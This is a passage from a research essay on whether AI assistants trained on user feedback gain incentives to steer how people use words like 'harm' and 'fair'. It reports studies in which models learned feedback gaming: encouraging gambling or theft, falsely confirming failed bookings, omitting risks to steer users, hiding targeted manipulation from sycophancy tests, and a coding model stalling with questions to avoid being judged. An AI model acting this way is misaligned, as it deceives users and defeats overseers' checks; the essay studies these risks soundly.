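Hardt's model seems the better fit for "harm" when people have their own grounds for using the word. A child with lead poisoning is ill whatever the assistant says about the paint, and the illness gives people a reason to call the paint harmful. When equal shares and need conflict, people have fewer such grounds for calling a division "fair", so lock-in is more plausible.

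Even for "harm", the signal has to remain independent of the assistant, and speakers' habits may not. At the stable point of 75%, speakers would say "harm" 70% of the time without the assistant. If this habit moves a tenth of the way towards current usage in each round, usage doesn't settle until it is unanimous, after about thirty rounds. This drift wouldn't occur if speakers only moved part of the way from their habit towards the assistant's reading. Hardt's result is therefore reassuring over a few rounds of retraining, but less so over a generation of speakers who learned the word partly from the assistant.

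### Chains of learners

Researchers who study language evolution call this longer process *iterated learning*. Each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's speech, then produces the speech that the next one learns from. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses learners who combine what they hear with a *prior*, the probabilities they would assign before hearing anything. It concludes that what such a chain transmits will eventually "mirror the minds of the learners".

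Suppose "harm" could have a broad or a narrow meaning, and every learner's prior gives the broad one 70%. Each learner hears one verdict on a borderline case, which fits the speaker's meaning 80% of the time. After hearing "harm", a learner gives the broad meaning a probability of

(0.7 × 0.8)/(0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 90%,

and after hearing "not harm", 37%. The learner then adopts a meaning at random with those probabilities. If everyone starts with the narrow meaning, 48% of the next generation have the broad one, followed by 63%, 68% and eventually 70%. That is simply the prior, and the original meaning has left no trace. Yet every learner responded correctly to the evidence, and none had a reason to change the word.

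Hearing more verdicts slows this process but doesn't change where it ends, whereas outside evidence does. If half of each generation learn from people who still use the narrow meaning, the broad meaning settles at 57%. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) states that the usual result depends on each learner seeing only its predecessor's output.

With other kinds of learner, usage can become more lopsided than the prior. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* reports that cultural transmission often amplifies weak biases, so that a slight preference in individuals can produce a nearly universal feature of languages. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes simulations in which Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik ran chains of 300 generations, each with ten small neural networks, starting from random meanings for words like "some"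 and "most". The networks learned *monotone* meanings more easily. "At least three" is monotone because it stays true as the number rises, while "an even number of" is not. The chains magnified the networks' bias towards monotone meanings. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing* (2026) notes that chains of human learners have converged on colour names that resemble those found across cultures.

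In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) built such chains from language models. They trained LLaMA-2 and Mistral models for ten generations, each time training the same base model on 50,000 passages from its predecessor. Rare forms disappeared first. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of their original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Irregular English verb forms fell by 43%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" lasted until the tenth. Chains that began with ordinary text and chains that began with artificially regular text ended with similar scores for how systematically sentence form matched meaning, as we would expect if they were converging to a shared bias.

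Filtering for the 70% of passages that did best on tests of communication (question answering, consistency and summarisation) preserved the match between form and meaning, while keeping a random 70% did not. Guo and colleagues compare this to earlier work by Simon Kirby and colleagues, who found that chains of learners with no need to communicate produced degenerate languages. The need to be understood would help keep the word "harm" useful but wouldn't necessarily preserve its old meaning, because people can still communicate well with a word that everyone has come to use more narrowly.

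These experiments measured grammar more than word meaning, and no people took part in the chains. A public assistant is part of what *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) calls a mixed linguistic population, in which people and models learn from each other. The usage that resulted would then depend on the biases of both. A company could measure its own model's bias in advance. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) measures a model's prior by running chains that converge to it.

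### Several readings that would each come true

When several readings would each come true, something has to determine which one the assistant ends up with. Abram Demski raised this issue in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine published on the forum LessWrong in October 2019. Two days later, John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because it would model itself like any other object, if at all, and would not have access to its own prediction while still computing it.

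In a comment on that post, Demski replied that much depends on whether the system explicitly searches for self-fulfilling predictions. If it does, it has "handles" for choosing among futures, and somebody has to decide how it uses them, even if only at random. If it doesn't, it may still settle on a self-fulfilling prediction without anyone looking for one. Demski imagined a person who often does whatever the machine predicts. As the machine learns the person's habits, the person becomes more regular, and the predictions that work best as suggestions persist.

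Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that training would favour a model that finds such predictions if its predictions affected the data used to score it. He agreed that a model trained on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way. John_Maxwell later conceded part of Demski's point in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*. If operators keep asking the same question and the machine considers its last answer each time, it can reach a self-fulfilling answer with no knowledge of itself. He suggested asking the machine to predict what would happen if everyone ignored its predictions. For "harm", this would mean predicting how people would use the word if they never heard the assistant's reading.

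*Predictors as Agents* originally made the further claim that a predictor will settle on whichever self-fulfilling prediction scores best, but its author later retracted it. Suppose a model gives 70% to one self-fulfilling outcome and 30% to another that is easier to predict. The outcomes then occur in those proportions, and training on them leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the second outcome's being easier to predict does not raise its share. The author now expects a drift over time towards outcomes that are simpler for the model to learn, much as in iterated learning.

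Retraining differs most clearly from a foresighted optimiser when speakers adopt whatever share the assistant announces. Any share it announces is then accurate, but the loss is lowest at 0% and 100%. A foresighted optimiser would therefore go to one of those extremes, while retraining on complete data would stay where it began.

With a limited sample, retraining also ends up at an extreme, though by chance. If the company fits each version to 100 verdicts, random error shifts the share slightly each round, and the shift persists because speakers adopt it. On average, disagreement falls by 1% per round and halves after 69 rounds. Once everyone agrees, later samples can't show any disagreement. With 10,000 verdicts, halving takes about 7,000 rounds, so the effect matters mainly for words and cases that seldom come up. Still, a loss of variety in usage does not by itself show that a predictor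 is steering.

### How accuracy can hide influence

A company that tests its assistant only by comparing readings with later usage will not detect self-fulfilling readings. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe this as a problem of "errors without error signals". They imagine police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high and don't know that a software bug has made the predictions essentially random.

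Suppose three police captains receive equally bad predictions of where crime will occur. The first sends extra patrols to the predicted areas. The patrols record more crime there, so the predictions seem to come true, which hides the fault and makes her trust them more. The second uses the predictions only to rotate officers through the difficult areas, without changing how heavily those areas are patrolled. She soon notices that the predictions are wrong and looks for the cause. The third sends officers away from the predicted areas, which makes the predictions turn out false, so she notices the problem too.

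King and Mertens distinguish two ways this can happen. A prediction may change the thing it is about, as when a teacher who expects a pupil to do well sets harder work and the pupil improves. Or it may change only the measurement, as when the teacher marks the same work more generously. Both could affect data about "harm". Speakers might change how they use the word, or the people who label their speech for the company might see the assistant's reading first and label doubtful cases to match. In the second case, the company's records would show a shift in usage that had not happened.

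The apparent success can then reinforce itself. King and Mertens describe a credibility feedback loop, in which people trust the predictor more because its predictions came true, and rely on it more widely. In an outcome feedback loop, the affected outcomes become data for new predictions, as happens when a company retrains on usage that its assistant has already influenced.

However, influence doesn't always change the result. King and Mertens also count a prophecy as self-fulfilling if the prediction causes an outcome that would have happened anyway for another reason. So an assistant could be the reason many people call an act "harm", even if they would otherwise have learned the same use from their parents. To show that the assistant changed usage, a company needs to know what people would have said without it.

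King and Mertens suggest controlled studies for this purpose, in which one group doesn't receive the predictions, though they note that people doing practical work often can't wait for such studies. In a study of how people use a word, the control group would also pick up the new usage from friends and newspapers, so the study would underestimate how much the assistant had changed it.

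## Whether language models are trained as trackers or as optimisers

Each of the three views is right about some kind of learner. Which one fits a language model depends partly on whether its training gives answers credit for changing users. This happens only if someone scores what users do after the change and the score affects the model's weights or the developer's choice of model.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual stages of building a language model. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it, often against a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. Newer methods add synthetic data based on a written description of how the model should behave, but human feedback is still central.

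### Pretraining on existing text

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text that already exists. If a sentence in that text calls a cruel joke harmful, the model's loss depends on the probability it assigned to those words, and its outputs cannot change them. Pretraining therefore does not reward the model for influencing what people write. Hardt and colleagues call this kind of training *ex-ante* optimisation, because the firm minimises its loss on past data, before anyone has responded to the new model.

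Earlier models can still affect the training text. If people have picked up a broad use of "harm" from one assistant, or posted its answers online, the next model learns from that text. This is repeated retraining, so if usage settles, it settles at a performatively stable point. New text also joins a large stock of older writing, which slows any drift, as outside data does in theoretical models of retraining.

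Pretraining teaches a model how people persuade each other, because the training text contains many examples of it. This gives the model an ability that later training may or may not reward.

### Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model

In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* is trained to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to score well with the reward model. While the reward model is fixed, changing how people use "harm" can't raise the score. A change in usage can affect the score only after the company collects new comparisons and trains a new reward model, so over several releases this stage also resembles repeated retraining.

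However, the raters judged the answers after reading them, so the reward model also learns which kinds of persuasion worked on them. Carroll and colleagues liken this training to an objective that evaluates everything a person went through according to their final state of mind. The training gives the language model an incentive to persuade within a single answer.

### Learning from live user feedback

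When a company trains on live feedback, the user's reaction to an answer becomes the reward. As in the trial-based method that Miller and colleagues describe, training therefore pushes towards the performative optimum, but only for reactions that arrive in time to be included in the reward. An answer that makes a user more lenient about cutting jokes is rewarded if the user gives it an immediate thumbs-up. If the user is still more lenient a month later, the answer gets no further reward, though the user's new habit will show up in later training data.

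Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training can produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and trained it repeatedly on conversations with users simulated by another language model, which rated each answer from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down.

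The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted approval for gambling or theft, and it agreed with extreme political opinions. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through.

The closest case to steering involved simulated users who were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It therefore raised its later reward by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues built the link between trying the risky thing and giving higher ratings into the simulation, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic. Their result shows that training can find such a strategy where one exists, but not how often one exists with real users.

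Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and gave it to them, while behaving well with everyone else. It could identify them by an arbitrary cue, such as whether they liked red or blue. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with people, showed no difference between this model and the original. Filtering the training data with another model often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to talk users out of booking instead of giving false confirmations.

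Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming*. They reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values. Their model mostly learned to get approval from users as they were.

Companies have since described training on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for Meta's chatbot on a million examples to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages. They trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on this prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a higher weight by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat.

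When training put too much weight on heart reactions, the chatbot began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, so these lines seem to have prompted hearts without improving the conversation. This kind of influence changes the feedback users give and need not change anything else about them.

Because the reward model stayed fixed during training, the chatbot could learn only from reactions to earlier versions. By contrast, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding company Cursor collects users' responses to the current version of its Composer model, turns them into rewards and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

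Composer also learned to avoid being judged. At one point it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. An assistant told to do what people call fair could similarly avoid proposing any division that people might call unfair.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder because they are trying to get things done and notice when the model fails them. This is plausible for code that either works or doesn't, but less so for a user whose idea of fairness has shifted, because that user has fewer signs of failure to notice.

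Evidence on whether real feedback rewards harmful influence comes from more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues classified these conversations by *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall.

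A standard reward model did not show this preference strongly. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best. Picking from more answers changed the rate of disempowering ones little. The prompts were artificial and the grader was noisy, but the two results suggest that a company changes the incentive when it replaces trained raters' judgments with its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

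### Long conversations and tasks

When reinforcement learning scores a whole conversation, an early answer gets credit for what happens later. If an assistant spends ten turns making a user more lenient about what counts as fair, and the user then approves of the next ten, the first ten turns get part of the credit for that approval. The model is then in the position of the foresighted optimiser. Carroll and colleagues' theorem on horizons gives conditions under which steering the user earns more reward if the conversation is long enough.

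Whether a language model is trained as a tracker or an optimiser depends largely on where its reward comes from. If an agent spends hours writing a program and is rewarded for passing fixed tests, it gains nothing by changing anyone's mind. It also cannot raise its score by changing the standard if a fixed reward model judges each step by what the user wanted at the start.

Carroll and colleagues show that such a fixed standard has other drawbacks. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns its user Charlie's values while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because a person whose views the system has kept from changing may express them again, which makes the outcome performatively stable. An assistant that has kept people attached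 to an old use of "fair" could likewise collect new data that confirm that use.

The incentive to steer is strongest when real or simulated users react throughout a long conversation and the model learns from the total reward. There is little experimental evidence on this case. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and harmful behaviour was not clearly more common than with one or two steps. They suspect that their training method was too weak, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen with better methods.

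Developers have reasons to score longer periods. Jackson and colleagues receive most feedback on an edit within an hour, but are adapting their method to tasks in which a user returns after several hours to judge the finished work.

### Choosing between versions

Developers also choose which version of a model to release. In an A/B test, they give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Each version's score depends on how people behave once they have it, so Hardt and colleagues class this as *ex-post* optimisation, which seeks the performative optimum. Selection can therefore favour a version that changes its users even if every version was trained myopically, as happened with population-based training.

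The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked useful on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

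The new version did well on most internal tests, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response and finished releasing the update on April 25. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

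According to four employees cited in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, users preferred the answers of this version, which the company called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Whether people return depends partly on how earlier conversations affected them, so choosing a version by its return rate can reward effects that no single rating captures.

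OpenAI has since said, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. It does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that the product is useful. But people also return to products that have made them dependent, so a high return rate could result from either usefulness or dependence.

In its first response to the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Like other longer horizons, this may reward empty flattery less but reward a model more for lowering its users' standards.

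A goal measured over months can guide the choice of reward even when training uses only reactions that arrive within seconds. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted retention. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. They found retention much harder to model, so they trained on hearts.

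An A/B test is a weak optimiser compared with training. Choosing the best of eight versions supplies no more information than three yes-or-no answers, while reinforcement learning adjusts the weights using many thousands of scored responses. But the choice also determines which training methods developers keep. In April 2025, users' approval helped to get a model released that had been trained on a new reward signal.

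Selection by A/B test may be even weaker for changes in word meaning. If a new use of "fair" spreads from one test group to the other, both versions of the model benefit and neither wins the comparison. A company that instead compares this year's figures with last year's would give the model credit for the shared change.

### Assistants that remember one user

An assistant with a memory could defer to one person's use of a word. It would then need to change only that person's usage to gain. In a theoretical market model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most performative power when it can personalise its decisions.

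Research on personalisation mostly aims at tracking. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a model learned writing preferences from users' replies. When the preferences changed, it quickly reversed its earlier behaviour to fit the new ones. But the researchers had set the preferences, so the model could not change them and the experiment could not have revealed steering.

*UPSHIFT* (2026) treats a user's satisfaction as a hidden quantity and infers it from past sessions. It assumes that after users give feedback, the next answer will on average satisfy them more than the last one. The comparison uses one standard for both answers, though the paper notes that a user's goals may change. If the first answer made the user easier to please, they could be more satisfied with the second because it is better or because their standard is lower.

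*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' wishes towards its own ends and then appears to serve those wishes. The paper argues that this could happen but reports no experiment. On the milder problem of sycophancy, OpenAI reported that memory made it worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

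### Pleasing users, changing them and gaining from the change

Three findings can look like evidence of steering: that a model pleases its users, that it changes them, and that it changes them because training or selection rewarded the change.

The GPT-4o episode and the hearts on Meta's chatbot are evidence that models trained on approval learn to please users. Neither OpenAI nor Meta reported whether its users thought or spoke differently afterwards.

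Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports two experiments on personal conflicts. People who talked to a sycophantic AI became surer that they were in the right, less inclined to apologise, and more likely to say they would use the AI again. A developer who selected models for return visits might therefore favour one that has this effect. But people might come back because they enjoyed the flattery, in which case the change in their views would be a by-product that did not help bring them back.

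Sharma and colleagues found signs that, in ordinary use, some people had adopted conspiracy theories the assistant endorsed and acted on them, for instance by ending relationships. Among rated conversations, those with signs that a user had adopted a false belief got more approval than average. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values got much less approval, often because the users said they regretted it. Feedback may reward a change as long as the person doesn't recognise it as harmful. But these data are observational, and the study did not test whether training on such ratings had made the assistant more likely to mislead people.

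The third finding requires evidence that the model would have changed people less if it had gained nothing by changing them. Williams and colleagues come closest to providing this with the hesitant users, but those users were simulated, and the change was in a decision rather than in the meaning of a word.

### A direct test with words

None of these studies rewarded a model for changing what a word means to people, and such an experiment may not exist yet. In the closest study, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled quotations from community conversations with themes such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model.

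The researchers scored GPT-4 by how well its labels matched the majority of five people, using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. It scored 0.47 against people who worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. The model and the quotations were the same both times, so the whole gain came from changes in people's labels. For the theme of basing decisions on data, the number of quotations given that label rose from 4 to 19.

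The steering term here is large, because the model's predictions had moved the data towards themselves. But the model was not trained on the score, so its suggestions were not optimised for that effect. Schroeder and colleagues also did not check how people applied the labels once the suggestions were gone. People may have accepted the suggestions at the time without coming to understand the themes differently.

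A direct test would have to separate the influence an assistant has anyway from the influence it learns because it pays. Suppose researchers recruit many small populations and record which divisions of chores or money each person calls fair. They then assign each population at random to one of three groups:

- In the *coupled* group, people discuss such divisions with an assistant. A week later, they judge new ones without its help, and their verdicts become its reward.
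- In the *uncoupled* group, people have the same kind of discussions, but the reward comes from a separate panel that judges the same new divisions and never talks to the assistant. If the discussions change people's usage, the assistant gains nothing.
- In the *no-assistant* group, people only give verdicts, which shows how much usage shifts by itself.

Suppose people in every group start by calling half of the unsettled divisions fair. At the end, the share is 51% without an assistant, 55% in the uncoupled group and 62% in the coupled group. The assistant would then have raised the share by four points without being rewarded for doing so, and rewarding the change would have raised it by another seven.

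The rewards in the two assistant groups should be equally frequent and equally noisy, or one assistant might learn faster. Each population also needs its own copy of the model. Because everyone in a population talks to the same assistant, each population counts as a single observation, so twenty populations of fifty people would give twenty observations.

The researchers could strengthen the test by varying which meaning is rewarded. The assistant would earn a bonus for proposing equal divisions in half of the populations and unequal divisions in the other half. If it changes usage because doing so is rewarded, people in the coupled group should come to accept whichever kind of division earns the bonus, and the two halves should diverge more than they do in the uncoupled group.

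In a further group, the researchers could reward the assistant for people's immediate ratings. Comparing this group with the coupled group would show how much of the change comes from the assistant learning to please people. To distinguish a missing incentive from too little training, they could first run the same set-up with simulated people whose use of words is easy to change.

Such a test would try to change how people judge fairness, so it would need their informed consent. A milder version could teach participants a made-up word from a few clear examples and leave the borderline cases undecided. The assistant could then change what that word means to them without affecting a word that guides how they live.

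## How far AI systems change human word usage, and whether meaning follows

An assistant can gain by changing how people use a word only if its output affects their usage. Researchers have measured how much chatbots change people's word choices, in recorded speech and in short experiments. There is less evidence on whether chatbots change what people apply those words to. A change in what people apply a word to may or may not change what the word refers to.

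### ChatGPT's favourite words in unscripted speech

Written text is a poor guide to people's own vocabulary, because a chatbot may have written part of it. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* cites an estimate that authors had used ChatGPT to revise more than a third of new computer science abstracts on a large preprint server by early 2023. From that year, markers of chatbot style rose sharply in the server's abstracts, but authors may have pasted the new words in from a chatbot.

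Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied recorded speech because people speaking without a script have to produce the words themselves. The latest version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes, about 737,000 hours, that a trained classifier judged to be spontaneous conversation. To find the words ChatGPT favours, they had GPT models edit human texts and compared the word counts before and after. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list for the early models.

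They then estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They used a weighted mix of other words, none of them favoured by ChatGPT, whose combined frequency had followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The mix's frequency after the release is the estimate. The table shows how far actual use was above or below it.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | Last six months recorded, to April 2026 |
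|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise is clearest in science and technology, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 63%. In sports podcasts, "delve" was slightly less common than expected.

Twenty-eight of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, out of 3,535, became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their estimates. The increase was statistically credible for 13 of them. The median word among the 36 peaked at about 50% above its estimate. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has stayed high. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become correspondingly rarer.

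A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a more uneven pattern in 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts on science and technology, half from before 2022 and half from after. Of 20 words that earlier research had linked to language models, 14 became more common and 6 less common. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, while "crucial" fell by a quarter. On a weighted average, the 20 words rose by about 23%, while 87 synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%.

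Their 47% rise for "delve" is close to the figure from Yakura and colleagues, but it is based on roughly 30 uses before 2022 and 50 after, too few for the rise to be statistically significant. Lex Fridman's show also supplied almost a third of the words in the later period, so a change in its guests could affect the results.

### Whether models start trends or amplify them

Language models learn from human text, so the words they favour may already have been becoming more common. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether the rise in their use reflects exposure to AI or ordinary language change. They also cite research suggesting that training on human feedback leads models to overuse certain words. If so, chatbots may be spreading the word preferences of the people who rated their answers.

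Yakura and colleagues tested the timing by repeating their analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared in other months. For the 28 dates whose 18-month follow-up ended before the real release, use of the most favoured words did not accelerate on average. The acceleration appeared once the follow-up period reached the release. The estimate for each word would also account for a trend that was already under way, at least if it continued at the same pace. It is harder to rule out that ChatGPT sped up changes that had barely begun.

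Amplification would still be influence, because usage would be responding to the model's output. But an assistant that could only speed up existing trends would be less able to steer usage. It might get people to apply "fair" more leniently if they were already moving that way, but it might fail if they were becoming stricter.

AI's influence on word use can also reverse. Use of "delve" fell after mid-2024, by which time people had begun to mock it as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoid words that make them sound inauthentic. However, newer GPT models had also stopped favouring the word, so people were probably hearing and reading it less. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, points out that the mockery and the change in the models came at roughly the same time and that the data can't separate their effects. A word that models kept using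 after the public came to dislike it would make a better test.

Han also distinguishes the spread of a word from a loss of variety. "Delve" can become more common while people keep using "explore" and "examine" as freely as before. Only a loss of variety would help an assistant that is rewarded for predicting people.

### Words picked up in a single conversation

An experiment can show more directly whether a chatbot changed someone's words. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with an AI partner. The researchers randomly chose which word the AI would use from each of several pairs of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used a word 58% of the time if the AI had used it and 23% if the AI had used its synonym. When asked to choose between the two words,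 they picked the AI's word on 63% of trials. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed any pattern in the AI's vocabulary.

The synonym each person saw was random, and people followed the AI in either direction, so an existing trend can't explain the difference. If choosing between words worked like deciding what a word applies to, the gap of 35 percentage points would correspond to an influence strength ε of about 0.35, higher than any value in the earlier table for "harm". But the figure comes from a single session, and both words were ordinary names for the same thing. In daily life, people also hear a word from friends, colleagues and broadcasters who don't copy the chatbot's usage.

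Yakura and colleagues think the pattern of contact could make up for some of this, since many people talk to a few AI systems. In their simulation, a source that always used one variant changed the population far more when it was well connected than when it was placed at random. The well-connected source also influenced people who had never interacted with it.

There may be limits to how far people adopt an AI's word usage. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of people and pairs of models develop shared names for things over repeated games, but pairs of one person and one model do not. In one experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short, analogy-based descriptions as people do. Messages in its games were then about as short as those between two people, but participants still rated human partners higher on every exit survey question. Adopting an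 existing word from an AI may be easier than working out a new one with it. A deferential goal would usually involve existing words, so this limit may offer little protection.

### From choosing a word to applying it

The podcast studies measure how often people use a word, not what they apply it to. People could say "delve" 50% more often and still apply it to the same activities. They could also apply "harm" to fewer kinds of acts but say the word just as often, if they talked more about the kinds that still counted. In the picture game, both synonyms already fitted the object, so nobody had to decide whether "mug" applied.

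Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, come closer to measuring a change of sense. They compared 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020–2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. For each word, they found the 100 words that occur in the most similar contexts and averaged their similarity to that word. A rise in this average suggests that authors use the word in a narrower range of contexts, and a fall suggests a wider range.

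"Ensure" became narrower. Older papers used it for many kinds of purpose, while newer ones more often used it to mean guaranteeing the quality of something, such as a set of annotations. "Utilize" became slightly broader, moving from "use to the fullest potential" towards plain "use". If this broadening is real, authors now write "utilize" where they would once have written "use", which is a change in usage and not just in frequency.

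Both senses of "utilize" appear in the earlier and later papers, but in different proportions. About 60% of the sentences in a group typical of the older sense came from the earlier papers, and 56% of those in a group typical of the newer sense came from the later ones. To see whether chatbots were responsible for the general change in style, Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 older passages and found that its versions used many of the same words more often. This test measured word frequency, so it doesn't show that chatbots caused the changes in sense. Some authors may also have let a chatbot choose "utilize" in their papers without changing how they use it themselves.

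Two sets of experiments tested how people sort cases into categories. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. On each of 300 trials, they answered and then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When the two answers differed, people changed theirs about a third of the time. Their first answers also became more biased over the experiment. Because people gave these answers before seeing the algorithm's answer on that trial, they are better evidence that the boundary between sad and happy moved than labels given with a suggestion in view.

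*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a similar effect. People who had classified invented medical images with the help of a biased AI kept making its errors when they no longer had that help. But the right answers in this task were clear enough that people could notice the AI's mistakes. Whether a division is fair is often less clear, which might make people easier to influence, but they may also hold their views about fairness more firmly than their views about unfamiliar images.

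A shift in what a word covers could be hard to notice even without an AI. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe research that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of a common noun such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others shared their own. An assistant could make one of these meanings more common without introducing a new word. A more lenient use of "fair" would be less conspicuous than "delve", which people noticed because it sounded odd in a casual sentence.

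### Writing assistants that shift opinions

The evidence on moral and political language is more indirect, because it concerns people's opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, describes two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about a public issue while an assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

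In a survey afterwards, participants' views had moved towards the assistant's side. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the shift was nearly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even in people who had accepted none of the suggestions. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it, before or after, did not reduce the effect. The same suggestions had less influence as static text, so part of the effect seems to come from writing with the assistant.

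*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for this. When an assistant with a definite view of social media kept suggesting text, writers spent less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on judging and developing the ideas it suggested. The assistant therefore influenced which considerations they thought about. Even a neutral assistant has to suggest some examples and framings over others.

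Chatbots can also change the wording of an essay without changing how its author uses words. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), GPT-5-mini revised people's essays using the same kind of expert feedback that human writers had received. The human revisions changed the essays' meaning slightly and in various directions, while the model's changed it more and mostly in one direction, even when the researchers had asked for minimal edits. A company that learned the meaning of "fair" from such essays would partly be learning how the model uses the word.

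A changed opinion may change how people use a word without changing its meaning. Suppose someone decides, after writing with a biased assistant, that the death penalty is unfair. They may now believe that courts convict many innocent people, and so be applying the same standard of fairness to new supposed facts. Or their beliefs about the facts may be the same, but they now require more of a punishment before they call it fair. In both cases, they call something unfair that they previously didn't. To tell the two apart, researchers could describe a case in enough detail to settle every relevant fact, then ask whether the word applies. Even if this showed that the person's standard had changed, philosophers would disagree about whether they had changed the meaning of "fair" or changed their mind about what is fair.

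### When a change in usage changes reference

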